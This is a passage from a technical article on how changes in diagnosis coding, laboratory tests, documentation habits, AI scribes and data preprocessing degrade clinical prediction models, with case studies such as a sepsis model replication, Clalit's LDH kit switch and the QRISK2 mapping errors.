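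Dascena's list of inputs has six vital signs and age. Epic's has more than 40, including laboratory results, drug orders, drains and wounds, and nine chronic illnesses that the team identified from ICD codes. For each list, the team trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads the hours in order. The data covered about 50,000 patients in intensive care from 2008 to 2019. The models used 24 hours of data to predict the onset of sepsis six hours later. The team trained all the models on data from 2008–2010 and tested them, without retraining, on later periods. It also retrained the Epic-style models without the ICD-based inputs.

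| Model (AUROC) | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic inputs, network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Same, without ICD codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic inputs, logistic | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without ICD codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena inputs, network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena inputs, logistic | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

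The network with Epic's inputs ended barely better than chance. Without the codes, it lost only 0.045 instead of 0.204 and held steady through the period that contains the switch. Yang and colleagues conclude that the change of codes was a major cause of the decline in the Epic-style models, but this isn't true for the logistic regression, which lost 0.080 with the codes and 0.082 without them.

Yang and colleagues argue that the models had seen only ICD-9 codes in training and could not use ICD-10 codes. That explains why the codes would stop helping, but not why the network did so much worse with them than without them. A possible reason is that the appendix to *AI Gone Astray* lists only ICD-10 codes for five of the nine illnesses (diabetes, hypertension, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and chronic kidney disease). The columns for those five were empty throughout the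 training years and began to fill in October 2015.

A neural network cannot learn useful weights for a column that is always zero in training, so it may keep the arbitrary weights it started with. Yang and colleagues' network also used batch normalisation, which divides each input by its spread in the training data. If the network normalised the diagnosis columns directly, it would have divided the empty ones by a tiny constant, and a patient's new diabetes code could have entered as a number in the hundreds instead of a 1. The team did not test this explanation, but it fits the logistic regression's result, since that model did not use batch normalisation.

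The replication is therefore weak evidence about retired codes. Only HIV, obesity, coronary artery disease and chronic liver disease had ICD-9 codes that could disappear. In 2008–2010 the logistic regression was no better with the codes than without them, so losing them could hardly have made it worse. The network's collapse may well have come from columns that filled up, whereas the heart-failure example involves a column that empties.

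Changes in how sepsis onset was recorded may instead explain why every model in the table lost accuracy by 2017–2019. Yang and colleagues dated sepsis using a standard definition, which requires signs of organ failure around the time doctors order both antibiotics and microbiology samples. Over the decade, staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay. Swabs fell by 57% between the first and last periods, and screens for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. Average recorded onset moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. A patient who developed sepsis at the same hour as before could therefore get a later onset time because staff took the sample later. Clinicians told the team that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships, which had changed its mix of patients, might explain the new sampling habits.

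Each figure is an average of three runs, without confidence intervals. Yang and colleagues stress that the results do not measure the performance of Epic's or Dascena's own products. They also did not consider that a hospital might retrain its model.

In the appendix, the team predicted death in intensive care from raw item numbers much like those Nestor and colleagues used. Their network was trained on data from 2008–2010, and its AUROC rose from 0.745 in those years to 0.777 in 2017–2019, over a period with no comparable change of record system. This supports the view that the new item numbers, rather than the passing of time, caused the collapse in 2008. However, a network that predicted length of stay fell from 0.661 to 0.564, so some models do decline even when the item numbers stay the same.

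### How recorded diagnoses changed in October 2015

The new edition had 71,486 diagnosis codes, up from 14,567 in the old one. Only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one match in the new edition, so a developer cannot fix most columns by swapping one code for another. Many developers instead use published grouping systems, which sort all the codes into a few hundred disease categories.

In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) examined whether the prevalence of diagnostic categories stayed the same across the switch to ICD-10. They used insurance claims from 2010 to 2017 for more than 18 million privately insured Americans under 65. In October 2015, the month of the switch, 99.8% of diagnoses were already in ICD-10. The team fitted trend lines to each category's prevalence before and after that month and measured the jump between them.

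Broad disease chapters, such as all diseases of the circulatory system, hardly changed, but categories in the finer classification systems were less stable. In the system that the US health department uses to adjust payments between insurers, 20 of 127 categories rose or fell by at least 20%. In a system from a federal research agency, 46 of 282 did. The table shows some categories from the payment system.

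| Category | Change in October 2015 |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | +131.5% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | +92.4% |
| Congestive heart failure | +4.1% |
| Diabetes without complications | −19.1% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | −54.5% |

The jump in heart attacks occurred mainly because the payment system began to include non-ST-elevation heart attacks, which lack a characteristic sign on the electrocardiogram, in its heart-attack category. The research agency's system already included them, and its heart-attack category showed no meaningful change. The diabetes figures changed because ICD-10 has single codes for combinations such as diabetes with low blood sugar, which the payment system treats as a complication.

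A check for empty inputs would have missed this problem because the columns still contained values. If the true number of heart attacks stayed the same, at least 57% of the patients in the new category would not have been in the old one. A model would give all of them a weight learned from a different group of patients. Nestor and colleagues' experiment shows how much grouping can help when the groups keep their meaning, but the meaning of these payment categories changed.

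Coders also needed time to learn the new edition. Ellis and colleagues found that some of the more specific codes were rare in 2015 and 2016 and became common only in 2017. According to *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, coders in Portuguese hospitals reported a temporary fall in quality after the same transition began there in 2016. A hospital that retrains a model on the first year of new codes may therefore need to retrain it again once coding habits settle.

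Coders' use of the new codes did not match the official mapping tables between editions. In *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?*, Nelson, Yin and colleagues (2024) used the US government's tables to group equivalent codes into clusters. They then followed the 687 most-used clusters in the records of the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. If the tables matched actual usage, each cluster should have stayed about as common after the switch as before. In a random sample the team reviewed by hand, 66% showed problematic changes, and 37% had no apparent explanation. The pattern also varied widely between sites, so one national correction would not suit every hospital.

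Other evidence is more reassuring. *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Yoon and Chow, 2017) found similar rates before and after the switch for most of 34 chronic conditions among a million patients in the same veterans' system. *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* reports very minor changes in the illnesses that make up the Charlson score, a common measure of how ill patients are. Yoon and Chow probably found less change than Nelson and colleagues because they counted patients with broad conditions over whole years. A patient whose doctor chose an unexpected diabetes code still counted as diabetic, but the same choice would move the patient from one of Nelson and colleagues' clusters to another. Inputs that describe broad chronic diseases are likely to change less between editions than narrow ones, provided that someone has defined them in both.

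Payment rules also affect coding. Under risk adjustment, an insurer receives more money for members with more recorded illness, and Ellis and colleagues note that many institutions encourage their clinicians to capture as much of a patient's complexity as possible in their billing. The data in that study came from commercial plans that rarely pay this way, so the jumps in the table arose where the incentive was weak and may not carry over to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The payment formula for Medicare's private plans moved to an ICD-10 basis only for 2024, as RACmonitor's *Where in the World is ICD-11?* describes, more than eight years after the switch to ICD-10 codes. A revision like that can change which codes are financially worth recording, even when the code list stays the same.

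### Models that kept their accuracy

In *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data*, Walker, Shortreed and colleagues (2021) found that models predicting suicide attempts performed about as well after the switch to new diagnosis codes as before it. Seven US health systems had built logistic regressions from visits between 2009 and mid-2015 to predict suicide attempts and suicide deaths within 90 days. The team applied the unchanged attempt models to 6.4 million visits after 1 October 2015. AUROC was 0.862 for visits to mental health specialists and 0.864 for general medical visits, compared with 0.851 and 0.853 in the original tests.

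Recorded diagnoses had changed considerably in the meantime. Among specialist visits, the share of patients with a personality disorder recorded in the past five years rose from 6% to 16%, and the share with an anxiety disorder rose from 62% to 80%. Calibration remained good for most patients but was worse for those at highest risk. In the top 0.5%, the specialist model predicted a risk of 17.4%, but the observed rate was 12.0%.

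The form of the inputs probably helped. The models used diagnosis groups such as depressive disorder, which researchers can define in either edition, along with medication, earlier attempts and questionnaire scores. They also used five years of history, so most of the data for a visit in 2016 was still in ICD-9. The test was therefore less severe than a sudden loss of every old code. The scores of the models for suicide death did fall, from 0.861 to 0.806 for specialist visits and from 0.833 to 0.804 for general ones. But the switch did not affect how states record suicide deaths, and with only 356 deaths the cause of the decline is hard to establish.

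Two other projects handled the conversion carefully. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* reports that a Canadian heart registry rebuilt its mortality model for ICD-10 and reached an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.784 for the ICD-9 version. In *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans*, the developers plotted how often staff had used each variable's codes over time and adjusted the definitions to fit. Such plots would reveal the kind of mismatch Nelson and colleagues found in the official tables.

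### Diagnosis codes as labels

Developers often use codes to define the outcome as well as the inputs. The model then learns to predict who will receive a code, which can be quite different from who will have the disease.

*Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared diagnosis codes with laboratory results for seven conditions that the results show directly, such as low sodium and acute kidney injury. The data came from a children's hospital in Toronto and from children and adults at Stanford. On average, the codes identified only 20% of the admissions in which the laboratory results showed the condition. When the results did not show it, the code was absent 98% of the time.

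The two groups of children were similar in age, sex and death rate, but their hospitals coded their diagnoses very differently. Laboratory tests showed at least moderately high potassium in 3.3% of admissions in Toronto and 4.6% at Stanford. Coders recorded a diagnosis of high potassium in 38 of 59,298 admissions in Toronto and 353 of 24,639 at Stanford. At most 2% of the Toronto admissions with these test results could therefore have received the code, compared with at most 31% at Stanford. Some of the gap may come from how the two hospitals extract their data, or from differences between Canadian and US practice. Guo and colleagues also found that coding in Toronto varied between wards in ways that had little to do with laboratory results, so a model trained there might learn to associate a ward with a disease because the ward's staff document more.

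The study compares places, but a change in coding habits over time at a single hospital would have the same effect. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 develop the condition. If coders record 20% of cases, the model's measured PPV is 8%. If a new documentation campaign raises the recorded share to 40%, measured PPV doubles to 16% with the same model and the same patients.

US coding of self-harm became more complete and accurate with the move to ICD-10, according to research cited in *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events*. Walker and colleagues used such codes to identify suicide attempts, so their before-and-after comparison measures a slightly different outcome in each period. But the recorded attempt rates were similar in the two periods, which suggests the effect was small in their health systems.

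Diagnosis codes are noisy even when the edition stays the same. *Large language models as medical code selectors* describes an experiment in which 23 clinicians coded simulated cases. Only about half of the codes they entered were appropriate, and they often left out secondary diagnoses.

### Yearly updates and ICD-11

New editions continue to remove identifiers. The US version of ICD-10 changes every October. The table shows the last three updates, as reported by Physician's Weekly, AAPC's *Brace Yourself for ICD-10-CM Changes on the Way* and ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*.

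| In force from | New codes | Deleted | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 252 | 36 | 13 |
| October 2025 | 487 | 12 | 38 |
| October 2026 | 190 | 30 | 4 |

The 2025 update also turned 16 codes into parent codes, which are headings for more specific ones. Coders stop using a code once it becomes a parent code, even though it does not count as deleted.

One of the codes deleted in October 2026 was for adults with a body mass index of 19.9 or less. Two codes replace it, one for 18.4 or less and one for 18.5 to 19.9 (Murphy, *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)*). New records will not contain the old code, which a model may have used as a sign of frailty. Both new codes begin with the same characters as the old one, so a program that matches those characters will still find them, but a program that looks for the exact old code will not.

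Physicians Practice's *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026) reports that the new code list applied to every insurer from 1 October with no grace period, by date of service for outpatients and date of discharge for inpatients. Insurers reject claims with deleted codes, so billing departments quickly notice a mistake. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, also told its claims contractors to review, update and test their local rules containing ICD codes (*Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)*, 2026). That notice is about claims processing, so a hospital's prediction model gets a similar review only if its owner arranges one. If the model reads a deleted code as zero, there is no rejected claim to alert staff to the error.

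Countries outside the United States are making a larger change, to the World Health Organization's ICD-11, which came into effect in January 2022. By May 2026, 132 countries were at some stage of adopting it, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). These stages vary widely. Ecuador, for example, set up its transition committee only in July 2026, as PAHO's *Ecuador establishes ICD-11 Transition Committee* (2026) reports. US hospitals still use ICD-10.

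ICD-11 also changes how codes are built. SPC's *Global developments and introduction of ICD11* (2023) describes its stem codes for conditions and the extension codes that add detail to them. If a program with one column per code treats each combination of stem and extension as a separate code, it will spread patients with one disease across many columns. If it keeps only the stem, it will lose any detail that the old code contained and ICD-11 puts in an extension. A table that replaces each old code with one new code cannot handle such cases.

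## Changes in laboratory tests and in what clinicians write down

An input's values can also mean something different about patients than they did in the training data, even when its identifier still matches and its column is still full. This can happen when a laboratory changes a test, or when clinicians change whom they test or how they write their notes.

### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organisation, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model uses 48 features to estimate each patient's risk of a hospital stay in the next year. Nurses then follow up every six months to two years, depending on that risk. The training data covered January 2018 to January 2019.

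One feature is the patient's last result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Noori and colleagues report that Clalit switched centrally to a new LDH test kit in March 2023. The feature's distribution had been stable until then, but it gradually moved away from the training data over the next 18 months.

The change was probably gradual because the feature holds each patient's last result until their next LDH test. In the first weeks, nearly all the stored values still came from the old kit. A plot of new results by test date would probably have shown the change much sooner than a plot of the feature.

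Clalit detected the change in mid-2023 while monitoring the distributions of the model's inputs. An investigation traced it to the kit. To estimate the effect on patients' scores, Clalit ran the model on past data at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction to the LDH values. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have shifted the absolute risk score by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1% for about 1%.

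The harm was small because LDH had little influence on the model's scores. Noori and colleagues point out that the same drift in a more important feature could have affected the final score. The type of model may explain why the effect was so uneven. Clalit's model adds up many small decision trees, and a tree's output changes only when a value crosses one of its cut-off points. Most patients' LDH values could therefore shift without changing their scores much, while a few crossed a cut-off that changed the score more. The simulation only compares the model's scores with each other, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell.

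### What the decision to test tells a model

Whether and when doctors order a test partly reflects how worried they are about the patient, as with lactate tests in Bern. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Developers often use it by adding an indicator feature that is 1 if staff measured something and 0 if they didn't.

Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, tested indicators against several kinds of imputation for predicting bloodstream infections in patients with central venous catheters. They used data from 30,862 catheter episodes at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Indicators gave a slightly higher average AUROC (up to 0.782) than filling gaps with the median (0.776) or estimating missing values by regression (0.768). All the data came from 2012 and 2013, and the team split them at random, so the test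 could not show what happens when testing habits change. Gao and colleagues warn that such changes could make the indicators unreliable.

An invented example shows how. Out of 1,000 patients on a ward, doctors suspect infection in 200 and order a lactate test for each of them. Sepsis develops in 40 of these patients (20%) and in 16 of the other 800 (2%). A logistic regression with the indicator m as its only input learns

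log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.89 + 2.51m

and so predicts a risk of 20% for patients with a test and 2% for those without. The hospital flags anyone above 10%.

Suppose the hospital then adds lactate to the order set for every admission. Or suppose it tries to save money, and doctors order the test for only half of the patients they suspect of having sepsis, chosen roughly at random. All three columns of the table cover the same patients, 56 of whom develop sepsis.

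| | Original policy | Everyone tested | Half as many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sepsis cases among them | 40 | 56 | 20 |
| PPV | 20% | 5.6% | 20% |
| Average predicted risk (true rate 5.6%) | 5.6% | 20% | 3.8% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

When everyone has the test, the indicator is the same for all patients and the model can no longer rank them. Staff would notice this quickly because the number of alerts rises fivefold. The cut in testing is harder to spot because alerts are as reliable as before, even though the model misses 36 of the 56 cases instead of 16. A real model would also use the lactate result, and a normal result would lower the scores of many newly tested patients, so the damage would usually be smaller than in the example.

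In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) formally define this kind of change. Let O record which tests a patient had and E the time since the last set of observations. In a clinical presence shift, the distribution of O and E changes, while the distribution of patients' true values, X, and the risk given X, O and E stay the same. The assumption that this risk stays the same is quite strong, because doctors may order a test for a reason that X does not include, such as how ill a patient looks. A new ordering policy then also changes how having the test relates to the patient's risk.

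The obvious precaution is to leave testing patterns out of the model. Jeanselme and colleagues examined whether this helps in 31,692 intensive-care patients from MIMIC. Doctors order fewer tests at weekends for patients who go on to do well, so the team trained survival models on weekday admissions and evaluated them on weekend admissions. They compared each model with one trained on an equal number of weekend patients. The transfer loss is the difference between the two models' scores on the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times.

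| How the model handled testing patterns | Transfer loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Averaged results by the hour | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Counted the tests | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Let old information fade (GRU-D) | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Used indicators and time since last test | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Also learned to predict the next tests | 0.011 | 0.009 |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring testing patterns makes models less robust, and they recommend the last method, which is their own. The differences between methods are about as small as the standard deviations, so the table can't reliably rank them. Nothing in the table suggests that leaving the patterns out protects a model, perhaps because the patterns remain in the data anyway. For example, if a program fills gaps by carrying the last result forward, a long run of identical values shows that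 nobody repeated the test. The change from weekdays to weekends is also mild compared with the introduction of a new order set, which can make an occasional test universal in a day.

Testing habits also shape labels, as in Boston, where less microbiology sampling coincided with later recorded onsets of sepsis.

### Templates, copied text and charting rules

The same problem affects any data that staff type in. Albu and colleagues note that staff generally document routine data more carefully when the hospital also uses them for national quality reporting. If pressure-sore checks become part of a quality report, staff will start making entries for patients without sores, and a model that treats an entry as a sign of concern will overestimate those patients' risk.

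Rules that reduce charting can reverse what a missing entry means. Suppose nurses used to record a full assessment every four hours, and the hospital now asks them to record only abnormal findings. A missing entry, which used to mean that nobody had checked the patient, now usually means that a nurse checked and found nothing wrong. If a model counts nursing entries, the count would also drop for every patient, although the nurses are doing the same work.

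When a ward switches from paper to electronic records, its data can appear all at once. The neonatology department at the Leuven hospital kept paper records until October 2013, so Gao and colleagues had to exclude infants under 12 weeks old. A live model would have started receiving data on these patients in the month of the switch.

A note template may print "denies chest pain" for every patient, including those nobody asked. Doctors also copy text from the previous day's note, so a resolved pneumonia can appear in the record for another week, and a program that counts mentions will treat it as a lasting illness. This padding is usually called note bloat. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, cite a 2022 study in which note bloat shifted the data and reduced the accuracy of prediction models that use notes.

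Adding a structured form can also make notes less informative. Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, cite earlier work showing that documentation of depressive symptoms declined when clinics began to collect scores from the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. A model that uses only the notes could then wrongly indicate that depression had become less common.

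### How AI scribes change notes

AI scribes are programs that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Their use is growing. The share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to an American Medical Association survey cited by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

The effect of AI scribes on note length varies. Castro and colleagues compared about 5,000 AI-scribed annual check-ups in eastern Massachusetts with similar numbers of visits with a human scribe or no scribe. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* followed 92 clinicians for three months before and after they received an AI scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared emergency visits with and without an AI scribe.

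| Setting | Average characters, no AI scribe | Average characters, AI scribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual check-ups | 7,932 | 13,629 | +72% |
| Same clinicians, before and after | 4,326 | 4,548 | +5% |
| Emergency department | 11,087 | 9,442 | −15% |

The emergency notes were still 690 characters shorter after adjustment for differences between the visits. The 72% increase may partly reflect that some clinicians who chose to use a scribe already wrote long notes. The before-and-after study avoids this problem and found a much smaller rise. Another study, summarised in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026), also found longer notes. A hospital that introduces scribes everywhere could therefore see notes lengthen in one department and shorten in another, and no single correction for length would suit both.

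AI scribes also affect wording. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts with the signed notes in 62,811 note sections from the University of California, looking for hedges, words such as "likely" or "possible" that express uncertainty. Where clinicians reworded a draft, they introduced hedges into 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedges from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". The shift towards uncertainty was stronger for one of the two vendors, so changing vendors might change how certain a hospital's notes sound. The study didn't include notes that the same clinicians wrote without AI, so it can't show whether signed notes have become more or less certain.

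*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) examines a related edit in 71,173 note sections, in which clinicians replace a patient's everyday words in the AI draft with medical terms. If the everyday words stay in, a program that searches for "dyspnoea" may miss a note that says "short of breath".

Scribes also make mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial products on the same 142 consultations and found failures in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard they applied. In one consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it. A prediction model that uses such a note receives a false input with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

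### More diagnoses: fuller capture or inflated coding

Some health systems report more diagnoses per visit with AI scribes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a Texas cancer practice where the number rose from 3.0 to 4.1. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that raise payments for Medicare's private plans rose by 14% per visit, according to the scribe vendor's published figures. HLTH (2026) describes an analysis of six large health systems that adopted scribes, in which visits at all six shifted towards higher-paying billing codes between 2018 and 2024. That period includes the pandemic, which changed who visited clinics and why.

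The increase could mean that scribes record real conditions doctors used to leave out, or that the software encourages codes the patient's condition doesn't justify. Either would affect a prediction model. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have heart failure, and the clinic has coded only the sicker 50, whose risk of dying within a year is 30%. New software then raises the number of patients with the code to 100.

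If the 50 additional patients are milder cases with a risk of 15%, the average risk among coded patients falls to 22.5%. If they don't have heart failure and their risk is 5%, the average falls to 17.5%. The number of codes rises by the same amount in both cases, and a model that learned to associate the code with a 30% risk overestimates in both. The difference between the cases matters most when the code is used as a label. Fuller capture makes the label more accurate, so retraining on the new data should help, whereas inflated coding makes the label less accurate.

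Evidence for fuller capture comes partly from the Toronto and Stanford comparison, in which codes missed most of the conditions that laboratory results showed. Software could therefore add many codes without inventing any illness. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* suggests that doctors may have under-coded because their notes were incomplete or because they feared prosecution for overbilling. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a Trilliant analyst explains that scribes also record how long a visit lasted, which can justify a higher code without any new diagnosis.

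A study at the University of California, San Francisco found that doctors who adopted scribes billed 5.8% more work units a week than those who didn't. Adopters also saw 2.8% more patients, so only about half of the extra billing came from higher billing per visit. Insurers rejected the same proportion of claims from both groups, which is weak evidence that the notes were accurate, because an insurer can check whether a note supports a billing code but not whether the note is true.

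The main evidence for inflation comes from insurers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, estimated that AI-assisted hospital coding helped add $942 million to its members' costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). According to *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery. The association found no matching change in patients' care. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked context. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies selling such tools blame the billing system instead of AI.

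These figures concern hospital coding software, not scribes, and the insurers have an interest in the result. Their central finding also fits both explanations. The association observes that many of the added diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value. A patient with a slightly low blood count does have anaemia, and the doctor may rightly decide not to treat it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a sample of the new codes with laboratory results and recordings of the visits.

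Longer notes do not always lead to more codes. In the Massachusetts check-ups, doctors recorded a depression-related code in 9% of visits with an AI scribe and 12% of visits without one. Codes may change again as insurers react. Dai and colleagues report that from October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. Visits could then look less complex in a model's paid-claims data even if the patients had not changed.

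### Effects on models that read the notes

No published study appears to have measured the accuracy of a prediction model built on human-written notes or codes after a hospital adopted AI scribes. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) comes fairly close. It uses AI-rephrased notes to predict death in hospital and readmission, but it trains and tests each model on the same kind of note, so it doesn't test the switch from one kind to the other that a live model would face.

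The best evidence from real scribes is in the Massachusetts study. Castro and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, read each note and score six groups of psychiatric symptoms from 0 to 10. All six scores were higher for AI-scribed notes. The score for negative emotions, for example, averaged 2.05 with an AI scribe and 1.57 without a scribe. Yet the patients' own answers to the depression questionnaire averaged 1.2 in every group, and the groups had similar ages and the same proportion of women. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because notes by human scribes were the longest but scored only 1.79 for negative emotions.

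Patients could still have differed in ways that a depression questionnaire doesn't measure, and AI-scribed notes may describe symptoms that other notes leave out. Either way, a model with a fixed alert threshold would flag more patients after clinicians began using AI scribes, even if the patients were no more ill. A model that counted depression codes would flag fewer, because those codes were less common in AI-scribed visits.

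In a simulation, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records of 300 patients from MIMIC, which predate AI scribes. Language models then wrote an account of the hospital stay from each record, and the team compared it with the doctor's own. When AI summaries made up half of the record, the rated accuracy of the main model's accounts was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied human text of the same length. This drop is about half the normal variation between two runs of the model, but all seven models showed some loss on a measure of textual similarity.

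Copied text and template filler had little effect, unlike in the 2022 study of older prediction models. Having an AI rephrase copied notes also made no difference, so the loss came from what the summaries contained and left out, not from their style.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added a diagnosis that the record did not support and worded it as a possibility. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's illness and in 16.1% when it does not. The model nearly always kept the hedged wording. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. The model had repeated 7 of those, and the clinician thought 5 of the 7 would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The standard quality scores for the accounts did not detectably change.

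## Preprocessing: how it hides faulty inputs and how to prevent that

Preprocessing hides many of the faults described so far. The preprocessing program usually has to produce a complete row of numbers for every patient, so it has rules for text that isn't a number, codes that match nothing and values that look impossible. These rules work well for an occasional bad entry, but when a whole feed changes, they apply to every patient at once, and the model keeps producing scores.

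Suppose a model uses creatinine in mg/dL, and the hospital's laboratory switches to µmol/L. A result of 1.0 becomes 88.4, although the patient's kidney function has not changed. The new number then goes through parsing, mapping, unit conversion, range checks, aggregation, imputation and scaling, and a fault at any of these steps can turn it into a plausible but wrong input.

### Parsing and mapping

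Parsing converts the text of a result to a number. If the laboratory's new interface puts "88.4 µmol/L" in a field that used to contain only "1.0", a program that expects a number may record a missing value. Results beyond an instrument's range can disappear in the same way. Albu and colleagues cite a D-dimer result of "> 7650", which a careless conversion would delete even though it signals a very high level. They recommend keeping the limit, 7650, as the value.

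A developer can find such losses by counting the entries that fail to parse and listing the distinct ones. The list will also show the many ways of recording an unknown value, such as "N/A", "Not specified" or "?". Someone who knows the record system then has to decide what each entry means.

Mapping assigns the result to a concept, in this case creatinine. LOINC has separate codes for creatinine by mass and by moles, so a careful laboratory will change the code along with the unit. If the hospital's mapping table lacks the new code, the program will find no creatinine results for any patient. If the laboratory keeps the old code, the program passes 88.4 to the next step as an ordinary result.

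Comparing how often a feature is missing on different wards can reveal mapping errors. Intensive-care staff measure vital signs more often than staff on other wards, so Albu and colleagues suspect a mapping error if these are missing more often in intensive care. If age is missing for 30% of patients, the likely cause is a fault in linking records, because hospitals know nearly every patient's age. A feature with no missing values can also signal a problem, since an earlier program may have filled them in.

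### The QRISK2 mapping errors

Mapping errors affected a widely used risk score in British general practice for years. QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The software company TPP had built it into SystmOne, its record system for GPs. In April 2016 TPP found that the built-in calculator was mapping some codes in the record wrongly. According to an NHS letter published in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, scores since 2009 might have been inaccurate if the calculator had filled in its inputs from the record. Scores were unaffected if the doctor had cleared the form and typed in the patient's details, so the formula itself was sound.

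The UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), reported that some QRisk2 scores were too high and others too low, and that the overall risk to affected patients was low. TPP temporarily disabled the calculator and fixed it by June. Up to 270,000 patients were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

Fixing the software did not correct the scores already in patients' records. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), GPs reviewed the affected patients until October 2017, and practices were paid £6.50 per patient with money from TPP. If practices had claimed for all 270,000 patients, the total would have been about £1.8 million. Entering a few patients' details by hand and comparing the results with the automatic scores might have revealed the errors much earlier, at almost no cost.

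A versioned mapping table makes this kind of review easier. The table lists each source code, the concept it maps to and the dates between which the entry applied, and the hospital saves the table's version number with every score. If an entry turns out to be wrong, staff can look up the scores that used it. The main drawback is the expert labour required. Albu and colleagues point out that even using a standard data model does not identify all the original items that need mapping. Finding them takes people who know how the hospital has configured its software over the years.

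### Units and ranges

If the program reads the unit along with the number, it can divide 88.4 µmol/L by 88.4 to recover 1.0 mg/dL. A program written when the hospital used only one unit may ignore the unit field. The field can also be wrong for old data, because some databases store only the current unit for each test. After the switch, an old result of 1.0 mg/dL would appear as 1.0 µmol/L, and the program would convert it to 0.011 mg/dL. Albu and colleagues suggest looking for such errors by plotting each feature's minimum, mean and maximum over time.

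*SurvBench* (2025), a program that prepares health records for survival models, converts all values of a feature to one unit. It also merges different spellings of a unit, such as "F" and "deg F", and logs how many rows it converted. The log is useful because the converted values don't show that they were recorded in a different unit. If the number of converted creatinine results goes from zero one month to thousands the next, the developer will know that the laboratory has changed its unit and can check whether it changed anything else.

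Writing unit conversions takes expert time. *Scalable Unit Harmonization in Medical Informatics via Bayesian-Optimized Retrieval and Transformer-Based Re-ranking* (2025), which proposes an automated method, notes that projects have often relied on rules and tables that experts compile by hand. *A Common Pipeline for Harmonizing Electronic Health Record Data for Translational Research* (2025) describes software that handles laboratory codes but not laboratory results, because the results need unit conversion and quality control by informatics experts who know the particular dataset.

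Range checks come next, and this is where the creatinine example can go wrong in two opposite ways. Take an invented logistic regression in which c is creatinine in mg/dL:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.44 + 0.5c

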